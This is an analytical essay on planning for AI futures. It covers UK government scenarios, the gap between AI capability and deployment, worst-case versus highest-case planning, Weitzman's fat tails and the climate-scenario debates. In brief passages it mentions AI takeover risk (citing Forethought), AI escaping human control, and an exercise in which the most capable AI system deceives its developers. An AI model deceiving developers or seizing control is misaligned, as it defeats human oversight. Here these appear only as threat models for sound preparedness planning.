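The Government Office for Science gives its Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios the same capability score but describes very different economies. In Slow Burn, firms give AI little access and autonomy because they worry about legal liability, unreliable systems and public hostility, so AI barely raises economic growth. In Open Frontier, firms often trust AI with a lot of access, and growth rises considerably. A system that hardly anyone uses cannot raise output much or put many people out of work. Some harms don't depend on wide adoption, since one criminal group with a good hacking tool can do great damage even if few firms use AI.

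A forecaster can also be right about capability and wrong about its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published predictions about AI up to 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo conceded the second point, which makes the example more convincing, although he is only one forecaster and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about a great deal.

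The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios also differ in deployment, though their AI is equally capable. In Augmented Growth, around half of businesses have adopted AI. In Transformation Economy, most businesses use it and many let it carry out entire projects.

### Two views of how fast AI spreads

The Government Office for Science generally assumes that better AI brings wider adoption, because more reliable systems suit more tasks and earn more trust, and its adoption scores follow this assumption. The office also expects competition to increase adoption. If AI does a job much more cheaply than a person, firms that adopt it should outcompete those that don't, and some will accept legal risks to adopt it before their competitors.

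The office allows for exceptions, saying that high capability could coexist with low adoption if developers or governments heavily restricted access, or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers persisted. Fewer people might then lose their jobs. None of the five scenarios describes such a future.

Narayanan and Kapoor think something like it is likely. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows, and it may require changes to organisations, norms and laws. They use "deployment" more narrowly than most scenario writers do, to mean putting a capability into a product that people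 can access.

Each stage can only move so fast, so faster invention does not necessarily speed up the others. The pair's guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the consequences of failing to modernise it. They therefore expect AI's effects to arrive gradually even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They point out that a new model's performance, whether disappointing or brilliant, is not evidence for or against their view.

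The two views differ mainly over whether the biggest obstacles lie in the AI or outside it. If a hospital will not let AI read scans unsupervised because the AI makes too many mistakes, a better model could remove that obstacle. But if the law requires a doctor's signature, the hospital would have to keep refusing until the law changed, however good the model became.

Better AI could overcome some obstacles to deployment but may not overcome others. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which 90% of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice as better. Greater capability may not change that preference. Another study found that people would accept self-driving vehicles only if they were considerably safer than ordinary ones. Better AI could meet that standard, though later than an engineer might expect. A planner probably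 has to judge sector by sector which kind of obstacle applies.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, but it matters less to someone planning for 2030, because the gradual period could easily last that long. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

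### What the adoption figures count

About one in four British firms used AI in 2026, more than double the share in late 2023, according to figures cited by the Government Office for Science. Less than a third of employees in those firms used it. If adoption rates were the same for firms of every size, fewer than one in twelve of all employees would be using AI through a firm that had adopted it. Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, so the true share could be higher.

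If the share of firms using AI doubled again at the same pace, it would reach half around the end of 2028, earlier than Augmented Growth requires. But that share includes firms where a few people draft emails with a chatbot, whereas the scenario describes businesses that AI has transformed. To know whether Augmented Growth is coming about, officials would need to measure how much work firms hand over to AI, as well as how many firms use it.

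Data on individuals show a similar gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In American data from August 2024, cited in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and quoted by oliviahelens, 40% of adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both figures are now two years old and have probably risen.

Medicine shows why the type of use matters. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that only about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Most doctors could therefore be using AI while the profession makes nearly all its clinical decisions as it did before.

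They are less convincing about ChatGPT. They dismiss a popular chart showing that it reached 100 million users in its first two months, and observe that it had only about 200 million a year later. Growth then picked up again. The British office puts weekly users at roughly 200 million in mid-2024 and 800 million by late 2025, a doubling about every seven or eight months.

Their better argument is that the number of users is a poor measure of what people do with AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 started choosing the appropriate model automatically. This supports their distinction between a model and a useful product, but it also counts somewhat against them, because one software change overcame millions of people's habits very quickly.

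There is less evidence on autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI to outside tools and rated how much autonomy each allowed. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI transfer assets or place trades, while earlier ones mostly let it read and analyse data. The institute studied which interfaces were available, so its findings do not show how often banks or investors let AI act alone.

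Studies of particular tasks have found productivity gains of up to 56%, but the Government Office for Science considers it uncertain whether firms or whole economies will see comparable gains. One reason they might not, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, is that earlier technology has already sped up much of the work that AI is good at, while regulation and other outside constraints cause the remaining delays. If a planning application takes ten days to write and ninety to approve, AI that halves the writing time shortens the whole process by only 5%.

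### Nine combinations

The grid below crosses three levels of capability with three levels of deployment. The capability levels are the three British trajectories, in which AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. With light deployment, few firms have integrated AI, and those that have limit it to certain tasks. With moderate deployment, up to about half of firms have integrated it, and people check the work. With heavy deployment, most firms use AI and let it run whole projects largely alone.

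| Capability | Light deployment | Moderate deployment | Heavy deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A few digital firms use AI for set tasks (Slow Burn) | Many firms give cheap AI their routine work and check on it (Open Frontier) | Doubtful: most firms let AI run whole projects although it still needs help |
| Middle | AI could do most remote jobs, but rules and habits keep it to drafts and searches | AI does much office work while people direct and review it (Augmented Growth) | Firms automate whole jobs (Transformation Economy) |
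| High | Doubtful without restricted access: AI surpasses experts, but few organisations use it | Professionals sign off work by AI that they can barely check | AI runs most projects and people approve them by habit (Take-Off) |

Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption in the British set of scenarios, but people keep control of the work only in Augmented Growth. They belong in different columns for that reason, and a single adoption score does not show the difference.

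Low capability with heavy deployment looks inconsistent because low-capability AI still needs intermittent human help, and firms that let it run unsupervised would soon have to pay for its mistakes. The combination could last a year or two if managers copied their competitors without checking the results, so it makes more sense as an episode within a scenario than as a description of 2030.

High capability with light deployment is doubtful for a different reason. If anyone could cheaply buy AI that outperformed experts, many firms would have a strong motive to use it, and AI companies need customers to pay for the next system. They may also need to learn from customers' experience. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reads the essay as arguing that each round of AI progress must wait for people to use the previous one widely. It also reports a counter-argument that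 an AI which becomes superb at programming may acquire general skills that help it advance in other areas without much feedback. If the essay is right on this point, slow deployment would also hold back capability, making this cell very hard to reach.

High capability with light deployment is more credible when access is restricted, especially if a government pays. In Take-Off, the US government has the newest systems to itself at first, gives its Five Eyes allies limited access several months later, and lets the public have them several months after that. Deployment is still heavy in this scenario because the public's systems are only about six months behind and much cheaper than workers. A restriction therefore keeps deployment light only if it lasts or leaves a large gap in ability between restricted and public systems.

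A developer could also restrict one function of a model. For example, it might sell the model to everyone but let only approved security teams use it to find and exploit software weaknesses. The model would then be deployed heavily in office work but lightly in hacking, and a planner would need a separate grid for each.

Heavy deployment is also harder to defend for 2030 than for 2040. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, AI reaches the stated capability only from 2029, so firms have two years at most to reorganise around it. The Government Office for Science compares adoption in Slow Burn to electrification in the early twentieth century, in Open Frontier to the internet in the early twenty-first, and in Augmented Growth to smartphones in the 2010s. It calls the pace in Transformation Economy and Take-Off unprecedented, and acknowledges that these two scenarios depend on AI becoming much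 cheaper than employees, Britain keeping its access to the models, and neither regulation nor a public backlash obstructing adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject the whole grid. They consider detailed scenario forecasting meaningful only to people who expect superintelligence soon, and they warn that mixing that worldview with their own can produce an inconsistent hodgepodge. That is a good reason to explain separately what would cause each combination. The grid can still show the disagreement. Under the British assumption, most futures fall near the diagonal from top left to bottom right, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to move down the rows for years before deployment moves far to the right.

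### What a single line leaves out

A planner who reduces the grid to one line from slow to fast keeps only the diagonal. The most important cell this leaves out is probably the middle-left one, where AI could do most remote jobs but firms use it sparingly. Employment statistics might look calm in that world. But if a court settled who pays for AI's mistakes, or one large insurer began covering unsupervised agents, firms could hand over a lot of work to AI within months. This wouldn't require a new model, so an official who watched only capability tests would get no warning.

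The single line also makes it harder to choose a policy. If every future with high capability also has heavy deployment, slowing AI development looks like the only way to limit AI's effects. But liability rules, professional standards and retraining act on deployment, where Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have the most opportunities to shape the outcome.

Deployment also differs between countries and sectors, whereas the best AI systems are broadly the same for everyone with access to them. Britain's health department recognised this when it adapted the official scenarios, assuming high capability and asking how the health and care system would use AI. It then chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which all score 4 or 5 for adoption. Although the department reinterpreted adoption for its own purposes, none of the scenarios it started with combined excellent AI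 with hospitals that hardly use it. A health service with old computers and strict rules on liability should probably test that combination first.

Politics can increase or reduce deployment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that scenarios should branch according to identifiable social mechanisms. It gives the example of corporate lay-offs, where the real cause matters less than whom the public blames. If voters blame AI for jobs that firms cut mainly because of bad business decisions, they may demand restrictions on AI. Such a backlash could move a country from moderate to light deployment while capability kept rising.

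### Shared socioeconomic pathways for AI

Climate researchers pair levels of warming with separate accounts of society, but no published framework appears to do the same for AI in full. The Centre for Future Generations comes closest. It lists the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs) among its inspirations, as a reminder to set AI futures within broader patterns of inequality, governance and environmental pressure. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre's staff combined expert consultation with morphological analysis to produce five scenarios. Each scenario combines technology and politics in a single story, so a planner can't easily pair the technology of the Plateau scenario with the society of the Diplomacy scenario.

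Climate researchers designed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways to cover different degrees of difficulty in cutting emissions and in adapting to warming. AI planners could similarly choose societies that differ in how hard it would be for them to deploy AI safely and to support people who lose their work. They could then pair each society with the same three levels of AI capability.

Other researchers have done the reverse and added AI to the climate pathways. *Chasing artificial intelligence in Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI already shapes how societies develop and might have outsized effects within the period the SSPs cover. *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) projects the spread of digital technology in each pathway, using statistical models fitted to historical data from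 62 countries.

Such projections could give AI planners a starting point for deployment, with different rates for richer and poorer societies. But digital technology covers much more than AI, and a model fitted to the past assumes that new technology will spread roughly as older technology did. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that assumption for AI, while Take-Off would not. Planners could use the historical rates for a slower deployment pathway, but they would need other evidence for a faster one.

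## Where to set the upper end: plausible, worst-case or highest-case

Planners choose the upper end of a scenario set according to likelihood if they follow the plausible-pathway convention, harm if they want a worst case, and AI capability if they want a highest case. The worst and highest cases can be quite different futures, but people often merge them because they assume that more capable AI must do more damage.

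### Three rules applied to one problem

Suppose an official who plans for hospitals has drafted four scenarios for 2030. The figures in the table are invented to show how the rules work. In practice, experts would disagree about how likely each scenario is.

| Draft scenario | Chance | AI time horizon | Days of hospital closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady Progress: hospitals use AI under supervision | 50% | 1 month | 2 |
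| Loose Models: criminals use cheap AI without safeguards | 8% | 1 week | 60 |
| Closed Race: two companies keep much better AI under tight control | 10% | 1 year | 10 |
| Cyberwar: a hostile state uses AI against hospitals and the power grid at once | 0.1% | 3 months | 200 |

Her worst case is Cyberwar, because it closes hospitals for the longest time. Her highest case is Closed Race, in which AI can do a year's work but hospitals lose only ten days. Under the plausible-pathway convention, she would publish Steady Progress, Loose Models and Closed Race. She would leave out Cyberwar unless she thought a one-in-a-thousand chance was worth including.

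The worst case also depends on which harms a ministry counts. An employment ministry would count lost jobs instead of closed hospitals, and might pick Closed Race as its worst case if the two companies sold AI that replaced office staff. The highest case would be the same for both ministries if they measured capability in the same way.

This difference is hard to see in the British scenarios for 2030, because one of them, Take-Off, combines the most capable AI with the worst security. An official who knew only those scenarios could easily conclude that planning for the most capable AI also covers the greatest harm.

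### Fat tails

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, made the best-known economic argument for taking worst cases seriously. Economists usually judge a risk by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results. A very unlikely disaster can dominate this sum if losses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) describes this as a race between the two in the extreme tail of the probability distribution, which covers the rarest and most severe outcomes.

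A tail is thin if probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes get more extreme, as in the normal distribution (the bell curve). It is fat if they fall more slowly, as in the Pareto distribution, which follows a power law. Weitzman compared the two using climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He set both curves to give a 50% chance of more than 3 °C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C.

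| Eventual warming above | Chance with a fat tail | Chance with a thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5 °C | 15% | 15% |
| 6 °C | 6% | 2% |
| 10 °C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12 °C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The curves agree at 4.5 °C, but at 10 °C the fat-tailed one gives a chance 20,000 times as high. The two fixed points are enough to recover its formula. Above 3 °C, the chance of exceeding a warming of x degrees is

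P(x) = 0.5 × (3/x)ᵃ

Setting P(4.5) to 0.15 gives (2/3)ᵃ = 0.3, so a is about 2.97. Each doubling of x therefore divides the chance by 2 to the power 2.97, or about 7.8.

If damage grows with the square of warming, it quadruples each time warming doubles. The range from 6 to 12 °C then adds about half as much expected damage as the range from 3 to 6 °C, and the range from 12 to 24 °C adds about half as much as that. The total is finite, so an analyst can stop at some high temperature without losing much. But if damage grows with the cube of warming, it rises eightfold with each doubling. Each range then adds slightly more expected damage than the one before, and the total grows without limit. With the thin-tailed curve, the total would be finite in both cases.

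The shape of the tail therefore matters a great deal when choosing an upper end. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, pointed out that an analyst can, at least in principle, guarantee that cutting off a thin tail at a certain point leaves out nothing important, but can't generally guarantee this for a fat tail. He also argued that tails tend to be fat when people have little experience of extreme events, because they can't gather enough evidence to rule out very bad outcomes.

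A planner can't tell from ordinary evidence whether a risk has a fat or a thin tail, so two experts could agree about everything a city normally plans for and still disagree widely about catastrophe. By Weitzman's figures, greenhouse gases equivalent to 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide give a 25% chance of at least 5 °C of eventual warming with a fat tail and 29% with a thin one. For at least 10 °C, the chances are 3.2% and 0.1%, a 32-fold difference.

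As Weitzman stressed, fat tails make extreme outcomes dominate only if damage also rises steeply. In the standard economic model he criticised, 10 °C of warming costs only 19% of world output, which is like growing 1.9% a year instead of 2% over two centuries. He found this hard to believe, but acknowledged that the model's author had never meant the formula to apply at such temperatures.

Losses can't be infinite, since people can't lose more than everything. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to put a value on the survival of civilisation, and his result depended heavily on that value. Nordhaus (2010) replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of the uncertainty and on society's aversion to risk. Weitzman's warning about cutting off the tail still stands, but planners can't cite the theorem as proof that any conceivable disaster deserves unlimited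 spending.

Forecasts of AI capability may have a fat tail. The software time horizon calculated for the OECD's Progress Continues scenario is 869 hours. If the number of doublings behind that figure follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three, the time horizon follows a lognormal distribution, which Weitzman counts as fat-tailed. There would then be about a 2% chance of at least six extra doublings, which would mean a time horizon of roughly 56,000 hours or more, nearly three decades of full-time work. The standard deviation is a guess. A long time horizon is also not itself a harm, so planners would still need to explain how AI with that ability could hurt people.

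### The dispute over "Climate Endgame"

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest recent case for studying worst cases. It argues that researchers know dangerously little about whether climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. It calls for research on outcomes such as the death of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of food supplies.

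Their reasons are mostly practical. Some methods for making decisions under uncertainty rank policies by their worst outcomes, so people need to know those outcomes to use them. Governments considering a last resort, such as spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, would need to compare its dangers with those of extreme warming. Researchers who understand how a disaster would develop can also look for early warning signals.

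Kemp and colleagues also show that harm can rise much faster than temperature. They cite an estimate of the chance in a given year that production falls by more than 10% in the four regions that grow most of the world's maize: 7% with 2 °C of warming and 86% with 4 °C. Studying each hazard on its own would also miss damage that can spread from one system to another, for instance when a cyclone destroys power lines and leaves people without cooling in a deadly heat wave.

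Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that such scenarios deserve study. But they thought that scientists and the public already gave catastrophe a lot of attention. RCP8.5 and its successor accounted for roughly half of all mentions of scenarios in the IPCC's last two reports on climate impacts. Burgess and colleagues feared that more emphasis on implausible catastrophes would crowd out research on plausible futures.

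They also warned that frightening scenarios can lead to bad policy. Mistaken predictions of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In 2021, Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, rashly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis. These cases show how much damage alarmed governments can do, but they are weaker evidence against worst-case scenarios, because a government that believes disaster is coming is acting on a forecast rather than a worst-case scenario. Planners can reduce the danger of overreaction by stating that a worst case is unlikely, although the history of RCP8.5 suggests that some readers will ignore that warning.

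Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, made the more important point for scenario design when they accused their critics of confusing catastrophe with high warming. Moderate warming can also lead to catastrophe if societies are fragile or respond badly, and the emissions scenarios that Burgess and colleagues counted do not describe such failures. So both sides could be right. Researchers may be giving too much attention to extreme emissions and too little to how a society might break down.

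The reply lists five layers where disaster could occur: emissions, the response of the Earth, the impacts, the fragility of societies and people's own reactions. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Kemp and colleagues add that the layers are not independent. If each layer keeps its 1% chance of failure, dependence cannot raise the total above 5%, and the total falls if the layers tend to fail together. The 99% is purely illustrative, so the calculation shows how small risks add up across layers but does not estimate the danger.

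The two groups are closer than their exchange suggests, because both use plausibility as a limit. Kemp and colleagues define worst-case warming as the highest plausible level, given theory and evidence. They concede that emissions as high as in RCP8.5's successor appear unlikely, but think the climate's response could still bring similar temperatures. Burgess and colleagues suggested SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario, with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100. The High scenario that climate researchers chose in 2026 goes further, with a central estimate of 3.3 °C. People who accept plausibility as a limit can therefore still disagree considerably about the upper end.

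### Where a worst case stops

Almost any disaster scenario could be made worse. The hospital official could add a pandemic to Cyberwar, then a heat wave, then a nurses' strike. Each addition increases the harm and makes the scenario less likely, and if she considers only harm, she has no reason to stop adding events.

*The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) suggests setting the upper end as insurance regulators do. Regulators require insurers to hold capital against the risk of their own financial ruin, and they base this requirement on how large a chance of ruin is acceptable rather than on the worst year they can imagine. The paper proposes that societies discuss cuts in greenhouse gas emissions in the same way, by deciding how large a chance of climate ruin they would accept.

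This replaces an endless search with a decision about acceptable risk, which is an improvement. In the European Union, for example, insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. But the result still depends on the shape of the tail. If a government applied a one-in-200 standard to Weitzman's curves for climate sensitivity, it would prepare for about 6.7 °C with the thin tail and about 14 °C with the fat one. Insurers can check many of their estimates against records of past storms, fires and accidents. AI planners have no comparable records for a system that escapes human control, so a precise standard could make their guess seem more reliable than it is.

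### Planning first for the fastest AI

The usual argument for highest-case planning is that governments may have little time to prepare. If AI can replace the best researchers at an AI laboratory by the end of 2027, a government has little time to train specialists, negotiate a treaty or wait for better safety techniques, so it has to rely mainly on methods and people it already has. That makes planning for 2027 more urgent than planning for 2040, which can wait a year. People can make this argument without believing that the fastest case is the most likely one. They only have to think it is likely and dangerous enough that having no plan for it would be reckless.

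*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives two common reasons for prioritising futures in which advanced AI arrives soon. Fewer people are preparing for them, so each additional person may achieve more. The risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is also higher when progress is fast, so there is more risk to reduce. Forethought accepts both points but doubts that they are enough to justify prioritising these futures.

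One analysis compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for the full automation of AI research. A later date gives people more time to understand the problem and to gather money and staff. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, has grown 10% to 25% a year. If that continued, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. But governments would also have had longer to act, so there might be less left for others to do.

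Forethought also estimates that a future in which people avoid a takeover would be worth 30–50% more if automation came in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize extreme power. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Those figures leave out how likely each date is. If a planner gives the 2027 case a 10% chance and the 2035 case a 30% chance, work on the 2027 case would have to reduce the risk about four times as much to be equally worthwhile. That could happen if hardly anyone else were preparing, but it is a demanding condition. Forethought calls its note rough and is not very confident in its conclusions, and any estimate of the value of the whole future is speculative. The argument is more useful as a reason to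 weigh urgency against likelihood than as a source of numbers.

Forethought also thinks that researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the short timeline, while funders may do more good in the 2035 case. This seems sensible, and it suggests that the time argument is more useful for deciding who should start which work first than for choosing a scenario for a whole government.

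Planning only for the highest case would also neglect harm from modest systems. The Government Office for Science warns that AI could cause significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability, for example through cyberattacks or because people come to depend on it. Open Frontier describes one such future. A government that prepared only for Take-Off might spend heavily on protecting a few laboratories' best models from theft, which would do little to stop criminals from using weaker models they had already downloaded.

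The highest-case rule also has no natural stopping point, because the OECD paper's formula for accelerating progress soon goes to infinity. A highest-case planner therefore has to decide which limits on chips, power or research would stop the growth, which requires a judgment about plausibility.

### What a plausible range offers and what it misses

Supporters of plausible pathways can argue that they protect a department's credibility. If a department bases its plans on a scenario that experts later call implausible, opponents may use it to attack everything else the department says, as Donald Trump did when climate researchers dropped RCP8.5's successor. A scenario with a defensible causal story is easier to stand by, even if events turn out differently.

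Scenarios also need to be comparable across departments. If each ministry chose its own worst case, the energy ministry might plan for a blackout and the employment ministry for mass redundancies, and nobody could tell whether their policies would work in the same future. The Government Office for Science hopes that departments will use its five scenarios as a shared baseline to keep their long-term plans consistent. A set that most departments accept probably serves that purpose better than a more frightening one that half of them ignore.

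The third argument is that a worst-case rule can misdirect a limited budget. In the hospital example, Loose Models has an expected loss of 4.8 days of closures (8% of 60), compared with 0.2 days for Cyberwar (0.1% of 200). If the chances are roughly right, an official with one budget should spend most of it on Loose Models. Under a worst-case rule, she would spend it on Cyberwar instead. Weitzman would object that she can't know the chance of Cyberwar is 0.1%, and if it were 3%, Cyberwar would have the larger expected loss. But she is equally ignorant of the chances of every other remote disaster she could imagine, and she can't prepare fully for all of them.

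The biggest weakness of plausible ranges is that the people who judge plausibility may all overlook the same possibilities. The British office left superintelligence out of its main scenarios in 2023, then added something close to it in 2026. The lower end can also be set too low. The best AI systems had already passed the ceiling of the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario by the month the paper came out. In climate research, by contrast, the top of the range stayed too high for years.

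Consulting more experts won't necessarily solve this. The Government Office for Science consulted over 70 for its first set of scenarios, but people who read the same papers and attend the same workshops tend to find the same things unthinkable. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that views on plausibility change over time, and cite the changing assumptions in successive IPCC reports. Planners can limit the problem by publishing their reasons and asking outsiders to challenge them. They can also record separately any extremes that don't meet the standard of plausibility.

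### The reasonable worst case in British risk planning

The UK government weighs likelihood against severity when choosing how bad a scenario to plan for. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, covers dangers such as pandemics, floods and attacks on infrastructure. For most of these, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe form of the risk that is highly unlikely but plausible. They exclude worse versions that they consider too improbable to plan for, then estimate the likelihood and impact of the scenario they have chosen.

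In the hospital example, the official would first decide how unlikely a scenario must be for her to ignore it, then pick the most harmful of the rest. If she ignored scenarios with less than a 1% chance, her reasonable worst case would be Loose Models. She would then plan for 60 days of closures, even though Loose Models is neither the most harmful scenario nor the one with the most capable AI.

Emergency services need specific numbers because they cannot plan capacity from a vague warning about a "severe pandemic". The register published in 2023 described a pandemic in which half the population fell ill and up to 840,000 people died if nobody took countermeasures. Health officials can use such a scenario to work out how many beds, ventilators and mortuary places they would need, and then decide how much of that capacity to pay for in advance.

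In December 2021, a House of Lords committee on risk planning criticised the government's system for assessing risks too separately, although one disaster often sets off another, and for looking only two years ahead. Separate reasonable worst cases for a cyberattack and a heat wave, for example, do not cover both happening in the same week. Kemp and colleagues made a similar criticism of climate research a year later.

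The government later extended its assessment period for accidents and natural hazards to five years, but kept the two-year period for malicious threats. The longer period helps with risks that build up slowly, but it does not solve the problem of combined disasters. Five years may also be an awkward length for AI, because capability could change several times in that period and a scenario written at the start might describe systems that nobody uses any more.

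The reasonable worst case also depends on the probability threshold planners choose. If the official ignored only scenarios with a chance below one in 10,000, she would have to plan for Cyberwar instead of Loose Models, and the load would rise from 60 days to 200. The word "reasonable" can hide this choice, so AI planners who use the method should state the threshold and explain why a scenario just below it didn't qualify.

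### H++ and the Thames

British climate scientists chose a different compromise for sea level. In 2009, their main projections were for a rise of 12 to 76 centimetres around the UK by 2095. But models could not yet properly simulate how quickly ice sheets might break up, so the scientists published a separate range, called H++ ("high plus plus"), of 93 centimetres to 1.9 metres by 2100. They thought the top of this range very unlikely this century but could not rule it out.

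A council planning an ordinary sea wall could use the main projections, while the owner of a coastal nuclear power station could check the site against H++. Keeping the two separate meant that users could consider an unlikely rise of 1.9 metres without treating it as the expected rise.

The Environment Agency used H++ in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan for tidal flood defences in London and the rest of the estuary. It based the plan on a sea-level rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100, but also tested its options against a rise in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres, which included higher storm surges as well as a higher sea. Defences for the full 2.7 metres would have been very expensive and probably unnecessary, so the agency looked for a sequence of measures that it could extend if the sea rose faster. These ranged from raising existing walls and improving the Thames Barrier to building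 a new barrier downstream.

The extreme case therefore affected which options the agency kept open more than what it built first. For example, the agency might have to reserve land for higher walls that it never builds. This approach works well because the sea rises slowly enough for engineers to measure it and respond. The agency expects to wait until around 2040 to decide on its defences for the end of the century.

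AI planners could easily copy the layout by publishing a main set of plausible scenarios and, separately, a range for much faster progress, with a clear warning about its purpose. The timing might be harder to copy. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from helping with research to surpassing its makers within a couple of years, much less time than a government needs to build a barrier or even pass some laws. Planners who think such speed is possible have to take some measures in advance, such as giving an official the legal power to halt a dangerous system.

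### Which rule for which task

A range of plausible pathways is the best choice for a shared baseline. Departments need futures they can all accept and compare, and a single extreme scenario would distort most of their ordinary decisions. A training programme for office workers, for instance, should make sense whether AI improves slowly or quickly. The range should include slow progress with serious misuse, as the British set does.

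A reasonable worst case, meaning a severe scenario with a stated minimum chance of happening, is better for sizing emergency capacity. Suppose a health service wants to know how many hospitals it should be able to run on paper records at once. If it plans for the average of several scenarios, it will have too few backups for an attack that closes twenty hospitals. If it plans for the most harmful scenario anyone can imagine, it will need more capacity than any budget could cover.

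To find points of failure, planners need worst cases and highest cases, including some that most experts consider implausible. Officials might assume that the country's most capable AI system is deceiving its developers, then check who has the authority to disconnect it and whether the phone numbers for reaching those people still work. What they learn can justify the few days the exercise takes, even if the scenario is very unlikely. Worst cases are more useful for finding weaknesses in hospitals or power grids, while highest cases are better for checking whether safety measures depend on AI being less capable than its supervisors.

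Planners should therefore consider the cost of preparation when deciding how extreme a scenario to use. They can discuss almost anything in a two-day exercise, but they should ask for a good reason to think the danger is plausible before spending billions on new infrastructure. They should make an exception for measures that would come too late if they waited for better evidence. The Environment Agency can protect land for a future barrier long before it knows whether London will need one, and a government can draft emergency powers over AI laboratories while experts still disagree about how soon it might need them.

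## Whether to attach probabilities

A planner who wants a reasonable worst case has to decide how unlikely a scenario must be before she ignores it, but most scenario sets don't include probabilities. Climate scientists argued in *Nature* in 2001 about whether scenarios should have them, soon after the IPCC published its 40 emissions scenarios and declined to call any of them more likely than the rest.

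### The exchange in *Nature*

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that people had to assess how likely global warming was before they could combat it. He thought that if scientists gave no probabilities, the people using their scenarios would supply their own, usually with less knowledge.

The IPCC gave no probabilities with its 2001 range for warming by 2100, 1.4 to 5.8 °C, which left readers to supply their own. A reader who thinks every value in that range is equally likely gets a 30% chance of more than 4.5 °C. One who thinks the middle value is most likely, with the odds falling steadily to zero at both ends, gets 17%. Even specialists made such assumptions that July, when two climate scientists treated 35 of the emissions scenarios as equally likely so that they could calculate the odds of different amounts of warming.

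Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all the possible outcomes and not guess which was most likely. Nebojsa Nakicenovic had led the IPCC's work on the 40 scenarios. He and Arnulf Grubler objected that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated observations, whereas the twenty-first century will happen only once. Emissions also depend on what societies choose to do, and they did not think scientists could measure the odds of such choices.

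The point about repetition is fairly weak, because a probability can also express how confident somebody is, and people often bet on one-off events. The point about choice is harder to answer. If ministers read that very fast AI progress has a one-in-four chance and respond by restricting the sale of chips, the chance is no longer one in four. This applies more to AI than to emissions, because a few governments and companies could change the course of AI within months.

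Schneider's argument also applies to AI. The developers of RCP8.5 wrote that it had no likelihood attached, but many readers then treated it as the expected future. An official who receives four AI scenarios without probabilities may well assign each a 25% chance, or ignore the two most extreme.

Three years later, Nakicenovic took a more moderate position in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), written with the RAND researcher Robert Lempert and others. They accepted probabilities for quantities such as climate sensitivity, which scientists can estimate by comparing models with past temperatures. They found the same methods less convincing for the social forces behind emissions, because these forces influence one another and may change over time. They also warned that officials tend to believe the expert probabilities that suit their own values and priorities.

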